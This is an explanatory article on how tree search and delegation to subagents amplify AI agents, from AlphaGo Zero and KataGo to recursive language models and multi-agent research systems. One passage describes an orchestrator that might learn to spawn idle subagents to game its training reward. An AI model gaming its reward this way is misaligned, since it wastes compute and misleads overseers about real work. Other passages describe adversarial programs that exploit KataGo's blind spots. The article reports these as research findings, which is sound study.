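After 100 simulations, the scores are almost equal, at 0.620 for move 1 and 0.626 for move 2, because the program always tries the move with the higher score, which lowers that move's bonus until the other catches up. But the search has visited move 2 far more often, even though the base agent's priors favored move 1. If the evaluations are right, a base agent that picks moves at random according to its priors wins 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and the amplified agent, which plays move 2, wins 60%.

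The 24 visits to the worse move still have some use, because in a real game the evaluations change as the search goes deeper, and move 1 might have had a strong continuation. The worse move's share of the visits falls as the search runs longer, from 24% at 100 simulations to 6.5% at 1,600.

### Why looking ahead helps

In the example, the base agent already contained the information that move 2 was better. Its priors favored move 1, but its value function gave higher values to the positions after move 2. A search can exploit this kind of disagreement because it can use the exact rules to compute the position that follows from a move, then evaluate that position with the network. The network doesn't have to predict the move's consequences from the current position.

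Evaluation also tends to get easier further down the tree. A position near the end of the game has fewer moves left that could go wrong, and once the game is over, the rules determine the result, so the program needs no estimate. One commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* pointed out that someone eventually wins a simulated game even if both players choose bad moves. Christiano agreed that this makes AlphaGo Zero better grounded than amplification in general.

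The priors let the search look many moves ahead with a limited number of simulations. An empty Go board has 361 points, so there are 361 × 360 = 129,960 ways to place the first two stones, and 1,600 simulations could cover only about 1% of them. AlphaGo Zero uses most of its simulations on a few plausible moves and follows those much further.

The search can therefore also miss a good line that the base agent rates poorly. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, sequences of forced moves that capture stones and may run across the whole board. A search only has to follow these simple moves one after another. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders only late in its training, although it searched before every move. They don't explain the delay, but a search can follow a long sequence only if the network gives every move in it a high enough prior or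 value.

Search can make an agent much stronger, but the result still depends heavily on the base agent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested two base agents in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. One was a neural network that had learned by playing, and the other was a heuristic made of explicit rules. On a 13 × 13 board, the neural network with search won between 81.1% and 99.6% of its games against itself without search. But it lost every game to the heuristic when neither agent searched, and again when both did, at every search budget tested.

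### When search is guaranteed to improve play

After eight simulations in the two-move example, the program had not tried the better move. A search that stops early can therefore leave the base agent's mistake in place, and it can even make play worse.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for when a search improves a policy. Let π(a) be the probability that the base agent plays move a, and q(a) the true value of that move. The base agent's expected result is the sum of π(a)q(a) over all moves. A search improves the policy if the expected value of the move it finally plays is at least as high as this sum.

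They give an example with three moves in which a search fails to meet this condition. The base agent plays the moves with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are 0, 0 and 1, so it earns 0.2 on average without search. Suppose a search has time for only two simulations and uses them on the two most probable moves. It correctly evaluates both as 0 and plays one of them. Its expected result is 0, which is worse than no search, because the base agent plays the third move a fifth of the time.

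The remedy is to draw the moves at random, with the base agent's probabilities and without repeats. The first move drawn is then what the base agent would have played. If the program has the true values and plays the best move it has drawn, it can't do worse than that first move, and it does better whenever a later draw is better. In the three-move example, two draws include the third move 49% of the time, so this simple version scores 0.49 on average instead of 0.2.

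Danihelka and colleagues' full method also uses the base agent's probabilities to compare the drawn moves, which is useful if the values are only estimates. It gives each move a random number from a Gumbel distribution and adds the logarithm of the move's probability, up to a constant. The move with the highest total is the one the base agent would have played. The method then adds a term that rises with the move's value. If a different move now has the highest total, it must have a higher value than the original move, because the rest of each total is unchanged. So the method never makes the choice worse, provided the values are correct.

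AlphaGo Zero's successors don't have this guarantee. During training, they add random noise to the priors so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves, and the noise can spoil priors that were already good. This matters mainly when the search runs few simulations relative to the number of possible moves. Danihelka and colleagues tested MuZero, a version that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules, on a small 9 × 9 Go board. With 16 or fewer simulations per move in training, MuZero failed to learn, whereas their modified version learned reliably even with two. On the full board, with 400 simulations, MuZero also did very well, and the modified version matched or slightly exceeded it.

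But the proof assumes correct values, and a game program only has estimates from its value function. More simulations can ensure that the search examines every promising move, but not that the value function evaluates the resulting positions correctly.

### How much strength search adds

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament in which AlphaGo Zero played with five seconds per move, alongside several older programs and its own neural network without search. The network alone played the move with the highest prior. They rated the players on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point advantage means winning about 75% of games.

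| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. No one could check that figure by playing the games, and it depends on results from players of intermediate strength. But it is clear enough that without search AlphaGo Zero is slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, and that with search it is far stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol.

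Part of the 2,130-point gain may come from using the value function v at all, rather than from looking many moves ahead, because the player without search ignored v. A player that used v to evaluate the position after each legal move and chose the best one would have separated the two effects, but the tournament did not include one. The network's own strength also depends on search, because it had learned to predict the moves that earlier searches chose, so 3,055 points is not what a Go network trained without any search would reach.

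KataGo, a later Go program of the same type and the strongest publicly available, improves similarly with search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that without search it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. They consider it much stronger than any human when it runs 4,096 simulations per move.

A developer could instead use the extra computation to train the network for longer or to train a larger one. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, compared training with search in the game of Hex. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved copies at many stages of training, and had them play each other and a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. All the networks searched 64 positions per move during training. For the comparison, he had networks trained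 on the 9 × 9 board search between 1 and 512 positions per move.

For every tenfold increase in training computation, an agent needed only about a fifteenth of the search computation to play equally well. This continued until the search was down to a single position. Ten times as much search was therefore worth about seven times as much training (0.85 orders of magnitude). Forethought's rough estimate for language models is similar, at about five times (0.7 orders of magnitude).

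Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that each could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Which one takes less compute therefore depends on how many moves the agent will play. Suppose a training run uses as much compute as the search for a million moves. A run ten times as large uses as much extra compute as the search for nine million moves, but it reduces the search needed for each move by 14/15, so it saves compute overall after about 9.6 million moves. Someone who wants the best possible answer to one question would choose search.

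The exchange rate also has limits. Jones found that any one network's playing strength rose with search along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off. The game, 9 × 9 Hex, was also small enough that one consumer graphics card could train an agent to play it almost perfectly in about three hours. His result is good evidence that search and training can replace each other when the rules are exact, but the number 15 may be specific to Hex.

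### Searching through text

The same algorithm can in principle search for a proof, a program or the answer to a question. The position is the text so far, and a move adds a token, a sentence or a proof step. The language model supplies the priors, because it already assigns a probability to every continuation. The analogy with Go is much weaker in other respects.

To limit the number of moves, *DeepSearch* (2025), a method that uses MCTS to train language models on problems with checkable answers, treats 256 tokens as one move. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per solution, its tree can be about 64 levels deep. The researchers also tried moves of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Longer moves made the search less likely to find a correct solution because they left fewer places for the tree to branch. Moves of 256 tokens gave the best balance between coverage and computation.

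A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a typical size, has 10¹²⁸⁰ possible texts of 256 tokens. Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, by the estimate that Wang and colleagues use. Nearly all of the possible texts are nonsense, and the model's probabilities rule them out. Even so, the search can't list every sensible next step the way a Go program can list every legal move. It has to sample a few continuations from the model, which may not include a good one.

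DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed R1, tried MCTS early in the project but abandoned it. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that text generation has an exponentially larger search space than chess and that a value model for partial solutions is hard to train. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how AI projects developed, connects the size of the search space to a limit DeepSeek set on how far the search could extend each node. The limit kept the tree manageable, but it could leave the model stuck with a solution that was better only than similar ones.

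If the search samples at most four continuations of each partial solution, and the model writes the necessary step 5% of the time, the probability that all four miss it is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If all four miss it, running more simulations below those branches won't find the missing step at that point. In Go, by contrast, a neglected move stays in the tree, and its bonus keeps growing until the search tries it.

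The problem with the value model is more serious. In Go, the program can learn v from millions of finished games, each with a definite winner. There is no comparable record of which half-written solutions are promising. Errors also accumulate over many steps. If the value model keeps the right branch 99% of the time and the search never goes back, the right branch has a 53% chance of surviving 64 steps. If the value model is right 90% of the time, the chance is 0.1%. MCTS is less fragile because it can return to a branch it has neglected, but it still relies on the same value model to choose where to return.

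DeepSeek's negative result applies only to using search to improve the model repeatedly, as AlphaGo Zero did. DeepSeek found that its value model was not good enough for this, but still thought MCTS could improve a model's answers at the time of use. For training, it switched to simple rules that reward a correct final answer, and the model learned to write the long chains of thought described above. In such a chain, the model can also try an approach, notice a problem and start again, but it decides for itself when to do this.

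Search is more promising when something other than a learned judge can check the work. The clearest case is formal mathematics, in which people write statements and proofs in a language that a computer can check. A proof checker rejects every invalid step, shows what remains to be proved, and recognises a finished proof with near certainty. Its role is roughly that of the rules in a game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose method appeared in *Nature* in 2025, combines an AlphaZero-style search with the proof checker of Lean, one of these languages. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though some took it days.

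Even a perfect checker can confirm only that a partial proof contains no mistakes so far. It can't determine how many steps remain, so the search still needs a value function to choose between branches. The checker also verifies a proof only against the formal statement. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and a mistake in the translation could have led the program to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

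Tests play a similar role for computer programs, but they are weaker evidence. A program usually has to be complete enough to run before it can be tested, so tests provide little information about the early steps. A program can also pass every test but fail on a case that no one thought to include, and a search that tries thousands of programs has many chances to find such a program.

For ordinary mathematics questions with a known answer, a developer can check each final answer against it. This is enough for training, where DeepSearch uses its search. When a user asks a new question, no one has the right answer yet, so the search depends on a learned judge again, or on a majority vote among the answers it has found.

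### When the value function is wrong

The two-move example also shows that search can make an agent worse when the evaluations are wrong. Suppose the true values are still 0.3 and 0.6, but the value function overrates every position after move 1 and returns 0.7. Move 1 then gets 90% of the visits after 100 simulations and 96% after 1,600. The base agent plays move 2 a fifth of the time and wins 36% of its games, while the amplified agent always plays move 1 and wins 30%.

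In this case, extra search reinforces the program's mistake. Averaging does not remove an error that all the evaluations share, just as averaging one person's repeated guesses does not remove that person's bias. The search corrects the mistake only if it reaches the end of the game or positions that the value function evaluates correctly, and runs enough simulations there to change the average.

Wang and colleagues looked for such errors in KataGo by training programs solely to beat it. They call these programs adversaries. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. It learned by playing against KataGo instead of itself, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

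Their first adversary exploited a mistake KataGo made about when to pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, some territory did not count while the opponent still had stones in it, even if those stones could not survive. The adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under these rules, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

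The adversary's win rate with this trick fell to 15% when KataGo ran just eight simulations per move. This is to be expected, since the game ends once both players pass, and a search can find the exact result by looking only two moves ahead. But the adversary still won 88% of its games against KataGo at this setting when it used a slower search that simulated KataGo's whole decision process instead of just its network's first choice.

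Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could no longer pass too early, and trained a second adversary against the new version. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and captures the whole ring before KataGo defends it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, and 72% against the unmodified KataGo with 10 million.

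KataGo's share of the wins rose from about 4% to 28% with more than 2,400 times as much search. The two figures come from slightly different versions of KataGo, but Wang and colleagues found them about equally strong. Against ordinary opponents, 4,096 simulations were already enough to make KataGo better than any human. The two attacks probably differ because capturing the ring takes many moves to prepare. If the network misjudges the positions along the way, the search tends to spend few simulations on the line that would reveal the danger.

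Human amateurs can beat the adversary, although it beats a program that beats every professional. No single ranking from weak to strong fits these results, so Elo ratings can't predict who will win. Human experts learned the same strategy and used it to beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help, so the weakness matters even when opponents can't train an adversary. By Christiano's standard for a better policy, high average strength is not enough once opponents know how to create the situations in which the program fails.

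KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether this had worked. A new adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 simulations per move. The developer added positions from that attack too, and the researchers trained another adversary, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations per move. All the adversaries won less often as KataGo searched more, though some win rates fell faster than others. The extra training made the attacks less effective than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but the weakness remained even with 16 times as much search.

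## Delegating subtasks to copies of the agent

In a tree search, the base agent only needs to judge one position at a time. An agent that delegates gives each copy of itself a whole subtask, and the copy works on it for as long as necessary before returning a result. This lets the agent handle tasks that are too large for it to read in one go. But the result also depends on how well the agent divides the task, explains the parts and combines the answers.

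### How delegation works

The orchestrator receives the task, divides it into subtasks and writes an instruction for each one. The software around it starts a subagent for each instruction. Every subagent begins with a context window that contains its instruction and nothing else from the orchestrator's work. It does the subtask, which may involve reading hundreds of pages, and returns a short answer. The orchestrator reads the answers, starts more subagents if something is missing, and combines the results. In some systems, a subagent can also divide its subtask and start further subagents.

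Suppose a company wants to know which of its 200 supplier contracts allow a price increase next year. At 10,000 tokens per contract, the set is 2 million tokens long, several times the usual context window. An orchestrator can start 200 subagents, each of which reads one contract and returns a 50-token answer. The orchestrator reads 10,000 tokens of answers, the same length as one contract. If the subagents all work at the same time, the user waits only a little longer than for one contract.

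The short answers leave things out, however. If one contract amends another, the subagent that reads the older one will report a clause that no longer applies. The orchestrator has read neither contract, so it can't notice the mistake. It could have told each subagent to list any other contracts mentioned in the text, but only if it had thought of this before seeing any of the contracts.

### From one hint to a shared memory

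In 2016, Christiano described a sequence of delegation schemes, the first of which involves very little delegation. A leader running the base agent's policy receives an observation. Before the leader acts, a copy of the agent looks at the same observation and suggests a hint. Together they have twice as long to think as one agent, and Christiano thought it should not be hard to come up with a hint that is better than nothing.

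In the next scheme, the leader chooses its own questions. It can create a subagent with an identification number and send it a question. The subagent's answer becomes the leader's next observation. The leader can ask the same subagent a follow-up question, or copy a subagent that has already learned something useful. The salt and sugar example works like this, with a person as the leader.

Christiano then let every agent create subagents, which makes the process recursive. He also let messages contain pointers, which are references to other agents. Instead of repeating everything a subagent has found, an agent can pass on a pointer to that subagent, and the recipient can question the subagent directly. A short message can then give access to a lot of information.

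The last scheme adds a large external memory that all the agents share. The software writes the observation into this memory and tells the leader only where to find it. Agents can send each other locations in the memory and run programs on its contents. Ought, which later built software for this kind of work, gave the example of asking why a character in a novel crashed a car. The novel is too long to include in the question, so the question includes its location instead. A subagent can likewise write a long answer, such as an essay, into the memory and return its location.

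With pointers, no single agent has to hold the whole input or output, but some agent still has to decide which parts to look at and what to ask about them. HCH, Christiano's idealised version of the recursive scheme, puts no limit on the number of helpers, but each helper remains as limited as before.

### How errors add up in a tree of calls

If every call splits its task into five subtasks, and the splitting continues for four levels below the root, the tree contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 calls. A fifth level would bring the total to 3,906, and each further level multiplies the total computation by about five. The waiting time can grow much more slowly, because calls on the same level can run in parallel. If each call takes one minute, running the 781 calls one after another takes 13 hours, but running each level in parallel takes about five minutes in total.

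Errors are a bigger problem than the amount of computation. If each call is right 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and the final answer depends on every call, the chance that all 781 are right is 0.99⁷⁸¹, or about 0.04% (one run in 2,600). For the process to succeed half the time, each call would have to be right 99.91% of the time.

Mistakes do less damage in some tasks. In the contract example, each subagent's mistake affects only one entry in the list, so with the same 99% accuracy, the company would get about two mistakes in 200 entries, and the list may still be useful. Delegation is much safer when the subtasks are separate items in a collection than when each one builds on the others, as in a long calculation or a proof.

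### Checking, repeating and voting

One remedy is to check each answer and redo the ones that fail. If a check catches nine out of ten wrong answers and never rejects a right one, the error rate per call falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The tree of 781 calls then succeeds about 45% of the time. Checking is most useful when it is much easier than doing the subtask. For example, confirming that a quotation appears in a document takes less work than finding the quotation.

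Another remedy is to repeat each call and take a majority vote. With three independent attempts per call, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The whole tree then succeeds 79% of the time and needs 2,343 calls. With five attempts per call, it succeeds 99% of the time and needs 3,905 calls.

Voting on every call works much better than voting only on the final answers, because it removes mistakes before later calls can build on them. Running the whole tree three times and voting on the final answers also takes 2,343 calls, but it is nearly useless, since each answer has only a 0.04% chance of coming from 781 correct calls.

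Capability amplification tends to cause extra failures, and Christiano proposed reliability amplification to offset them. Three copies of the agent discuss the problem, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the process picks at random among those with the most votes. If one copy is faulty, the two sound ones have to recognise each other's proposals as better than the faulty copy's.

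This is harder than an ordinary majority vote because many questions have more than one good answer. In Christiano's example, an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. Three copies will probably give three different answers, so counting votes does not help. The failure rate stays at 1% unless the copies can agree on one of the good answers.

Long projects are harder because three agents may each propose a sensible first step that belongs to a different plan. Once the process picks one of these steps, it depends on the agent that proposed it, because the other two can't continue that agent's plan. Christiano's solution is for the agents to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue, though this takes time they would otherwise spend on the task. He also noted that the scheme needs agents of roughly equal ability, since a faulty agent that is much more capable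 than the others could persuade them to choose badly.

Voting also relies on the agent being right more often than wrong on each question. If it is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, a vote among three answers lowers its accuracy to 35%. An agent can be 99% accurate overall and still fail nearly always on a few questions. Voting makes failure on these questions even more likely, and if the final result depends on every call in the tree, one such failure is enough to make it wrong.

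### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success for this approach, on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but almost never with many more. Six disks take 63 moves, and the 20 disks that Meyerson and colleagues used take 1,048,575.

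They gave each move to a separate agent. Each agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the next agent continued from there. The agents all ran GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write long reasoning before it answers.

For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the chance of choosing the right move with a lead of k votes is

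1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With one error per thousand answers and no voting, the chance of completing a million moves is practically zero. By this formula, a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step. Splitting the task into single moves is essential because when an agent makes many moves per answer, two answers rarely match exactly, and the expected amount of computation rises exponentially with the number of moves.

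The system also discarded as suspect any response that was longer than 750 tokens or did not follow the required format, even if software could have repaired the format. In the researchers' tests, error rates rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten once a response passed 700 tokens. Few responses were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding them still mattered because such mistakes tended to recur on the same move, where they could outvote the right answer.

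The run finished without a wrong move. The researchers report that most moves needed only the first few votes, but one took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. The system needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million in total.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers put a complete strategy in every prompt, so no agent had to work out how to solve the puzzle. Each agent otherwise needed only the current position and the last move, which fit in a short text. The strategy allowed only one right move at each step, so the software could count votes by looking for identical answers. The moves were about equally difficult and the researchers knew the right answer to each, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and calculate the necessary vote lead before paying for the full run.

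Few real tasks have all these properties. Dividing the work into subtasks also took no intelligence, since an ordinary program passed the position from one agent to the next, and the puzzle has a well-known solution that takes a few lines of code. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which includes making the plan. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had agents propose ways to split the problem and other agents vote on the proposals. They call the results promising, but the million-move run is evidence about correcting errors, not about dividing an unfamiliar task.

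### People who each saw only part of a problem

In a project it called factored cognition, Ought studied how much of the thinking in an unfamiliar task can be split into small pieces that separate people do. In the design its founder presented in May 2018, each question has its own workspace, and a different person works in each one. That person has a short time, such as 15 minutes, and can work on the answer, ask subquestions or open a pointer to a longer text. Each subquestion gets its own workspace. A budget limits the size of the resulting tree, and each person decides how to divide their share among their subquestions.

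The people in such a tree can't talk to each other, and each knows only what is in the question and the answers to subquestions. Human teams normally work more efficiently because they share background and develop a common understanding over time. Ought deliberately gave up this efficiency so that all the relevant information would be visible in the written record. This puts people in roughly the same position as subagents with fresh context windows.

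The 2018 presentation used examples, including arithmetic, estimates of unknown quantities and causal reasoning, to illustrate how a tree could handle each kind of problem. The examples did not measure how well people did this. Ought reported a more direct test in early 2020. It wrote short structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, then showed each participant only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, to test whether these separate judgements would reveal which arguments were bad.

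They did so in some cases, because the argument for a false claim often contained a step that looked implausible by itself. But participants disagreed a lot about whether particular steps were valid. Ought concluded that the method was brittle in its current form, even for arguments with only a few steps. It expected that larger trees, more kinds of evidence and better guidelines would help.

These results fit the calculations above. If people disagree about single steps, a tree that needs every judgement to be right will fail quickly as it grows. Voting can help with careless mistakes, but when people disagree about what counts as a valid step, there may be no stable majority to find. The experiment also did not test the work of dividing an argument into steps, because participants only evaluated arguments that someone else had already divided.

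### A model that calls itself on parts of its input

Language models have made it practical to run trees that would need thousands of people. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, first published December 2025) describes a system that closely resembles Christiano's scheme with shared memory. The software stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session, whereas normally the text would go straight into the model's context window. It gives the model only the text's length, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call a language model on each piece.

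Because the calls happen inside code, the model doesn't have to write out every instruction. With a loop of a few lines, it can ask the same question about each of 10,000 entries and store the replies in another variable. It can then count or sort the replies with ordinary code. It can also assemble an answer longer than its context window.

Zhang and colleagues varied the depth of recursion. At depth 0, the model can use the Python session but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can make calls that return text. At depth 2 or 3, the models it calls get Python sessions too and can delegate further. The researchers tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, on four tasks:

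| Task and model | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code, GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about code, Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Research in 1,000 documents, GPT-5 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Research in 1,000 documents, Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Labelling and counting entries, GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
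| Labelling and counting entries, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries, GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries, Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

The documents in the research task were 6 to 11 million tokens long and did not fit in either model's context window, which explains the scores of zero. Yet GPT-5 reached 88.0 on this task at depth 0, without delegating anything. Most of the gain there came from storing the text outside the context window and searching it with code.

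Delegation made a clearer difference when the model had to understand nearly every entry. Without delegation, the models resorted to keyword searches. The task of finding pairs is the best example, because GPT-5 alone scored close to zero even though the 32,000-token input fit easily in its context window. With delegation, it scored 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3, while the average cost per question rose from 16 cents to 33 and then 39 cents.

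Increasing the recursion depth from 1 to 3 raised GPT-5's average over the four tasks from 66.8 to 71.0 but slightly lowered Qwen3-Coder's, from 43.0 to 41.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which often made its outputs fail. Beyond depth 1, the models that the main model calls also have to write working code, so syntax errors can make the subtasks fail too.

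This explanation is plausible but doesn't account for all the results. On the research task, Qwen3-Coder improved by more than 20 points between depth 1 and depth 2, although its subagents had to write code there too. The syntax error counts also came only from the depth-1 runs. The average combines large gains and large losses, so the best depth seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

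In the GPT-5 system, GPT-5 called the smaller GPT-5-mini to save money, so the system was not made of identical copies. Its costs varied widely. The median run cost less than the median run of the model alone, but a few runs in which the system struggled to find an answer raised the average. A loop that starts calls can become very expensive if the model writes it badly.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on long reasoning problems made of subproblems that depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with recursion. The increase came mainly from chess and logic, while the share of problems solved fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, GPT-5.2 solved 65.6% overall and did better in every subject than it had alone. The model could apparently do many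 of the subtasks but needed people to tell it how to find them.

### Research with a team of agents

Companies now sell systems in which a model delegates to others. The best-known early account of one is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes the research feature of its Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the work, starts several subagents that search the web in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to continue. It saves its plan outside its context window to avoid losing it in a long session. At the end, a separate agent matches the report's claims to sources.

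On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed. As with the contracts, each subagent could do its part without knowing what the others had found.

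The 90.2% figure comes from Anthropic's own test, which outsiders can't repeat. The gain also took more computation. Anthropic reports that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test that involves finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. Testing whether a single agent would do as well requires giving it the same number of tokens as the team.

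Early versions of the system delegated badly. They started 50 subagents for simple questions and kept searching for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic made the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its subtask. Anthropic also wrote rules for how much effort to spend, from one agent making three to ten tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research.

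The subagents could not coordinate with each other. The lead agent could not redirect them while they worked, and it had to wait for the slowest one before continuing. Anthropic therefore considered the design a poor fit for work with many dependencies between its parts, which in 2025 it thought included most programming.

### Training the orchestrator

Anthropic improved delegation mainly by rewriting its instructions to the agents. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, instead trained its model to delegate. Its K2.5 announcement on the Kimi website in January 2026 describes an "agent swarm" of up to 100 subagents, with up to 1,500 tool calls between them. The model decides what subagents to create and how to organise them.

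Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Training a whole team this way is difficult because a wrong final answer does not show whether the orchestrator divided the task badly or a subagent made a mistake. Moonshot therefore kept the subagents fixed while training the orchestrator. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), this avoided both the problem of assigning blame and unstable training.

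An orchestrator might also learn to start many subagents that do nothing useful. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot discouraged this with a measure called critical steps, which counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If an orchestrator takes ten steps and five subagents take 20 steps each in parallel, the count is 30. If one subagent does all 100 steps while the other four are idle, the count is 110. Extra subagents therefore lower the count only if they take over part of the work.

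Moonshot reports that in tests that involved filling in large tables from the web, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised the score from 72.8% to 79.0% on a measure that gives credit for each correct item. As in the S&P 500 example, the entries are largely independent, and a mistake in one does not affect the others.

The BrowseComp results show how easily a comparison can exaggerate the value of delegation. The model card for *Kimi K2.5* gives a score of 60.6 for the model alone and 78.4 for the swarm, a difference of 17.8 points. But the model alone scored 74.9 when the software managed its context window during long searches, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Much of the benefit of fresh context windows may therefore be available without subagents, at least on this test.

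The survey reports that Moonshot's later K2.6 supports up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, and notes that these numbers come from product material. A larger swarm is not necessarily better.

### How well current models organise a team

In August 2026, researchers outside the large model developers published *SwarmBench*, a test of orchestrators (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It gave ten models the same pool of smaller models to use as subagents on 400 problems from eight kinds of task. The orchestrators could not use tools or solve the problems themselves, and they saw only part of each problem. Differences in the results therefore came largely from how the models divided the work, chose subagents and combined the answers, although a strong model could still put some of its own knowledge into its instructions to the subagents.

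Average scores differed widely between orchestrators. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. A small version of Qwen3 scored 25.2, barely more than the 24.4 of GPT-5-mini, the best of the pool models working alone. The small Qwen3 also often cost more to run than a larger model from the same family, while getting worse results. A weak orchestrator can waste most of what its subagents could contribute.

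The comparison does not show whether the strongest orchestrators benefit from a team. Gao and colleagues tested only one orchestrator both ways, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 23.8 alone and 33.1 with a team. They did not test GPT-5.4 alone, so its score of 50.5 with a team of weaker models could be higher or lower than what it would have scored alone with the full problem and the same tools.

A language model also graded each stage of the process. Combining the answers received lower grades than dividing the task or assigning the parts, and weaker models had particular trouble with it. The orchestrator has to reconcile conflicting answers, notice gaps and combine many short reports into one coherent result. Starting more subagents can make this harder. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once in these tests, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number, because saving time depended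 on avoiding repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

A newer system, *AutoSwarm* (October 2026), aims to make agents' work easier to combine by first defining each agent's contribution and the conditions it must meet. The agents then review each other's work in a shared record before later steps build on it. On LongCLI-Bench, a set of long programming tasks, the system completed a larger share of tasks than baseline agents, by 10.0 percentage points with MiniMax-M3, 12.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15.0 with GPT-5.6-Luna.

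These are the developers' own averages over two runs. All the reported changes are multiples of 2.5 points, as they would be if 20 tasks were each run twice. In that case, a gain of 10 points would be four more successes in 40 attempts. Still, the gain appeared in both runs with all three models, on the type of work that Anthropic had considered a poor fit for delegation a year earlier.

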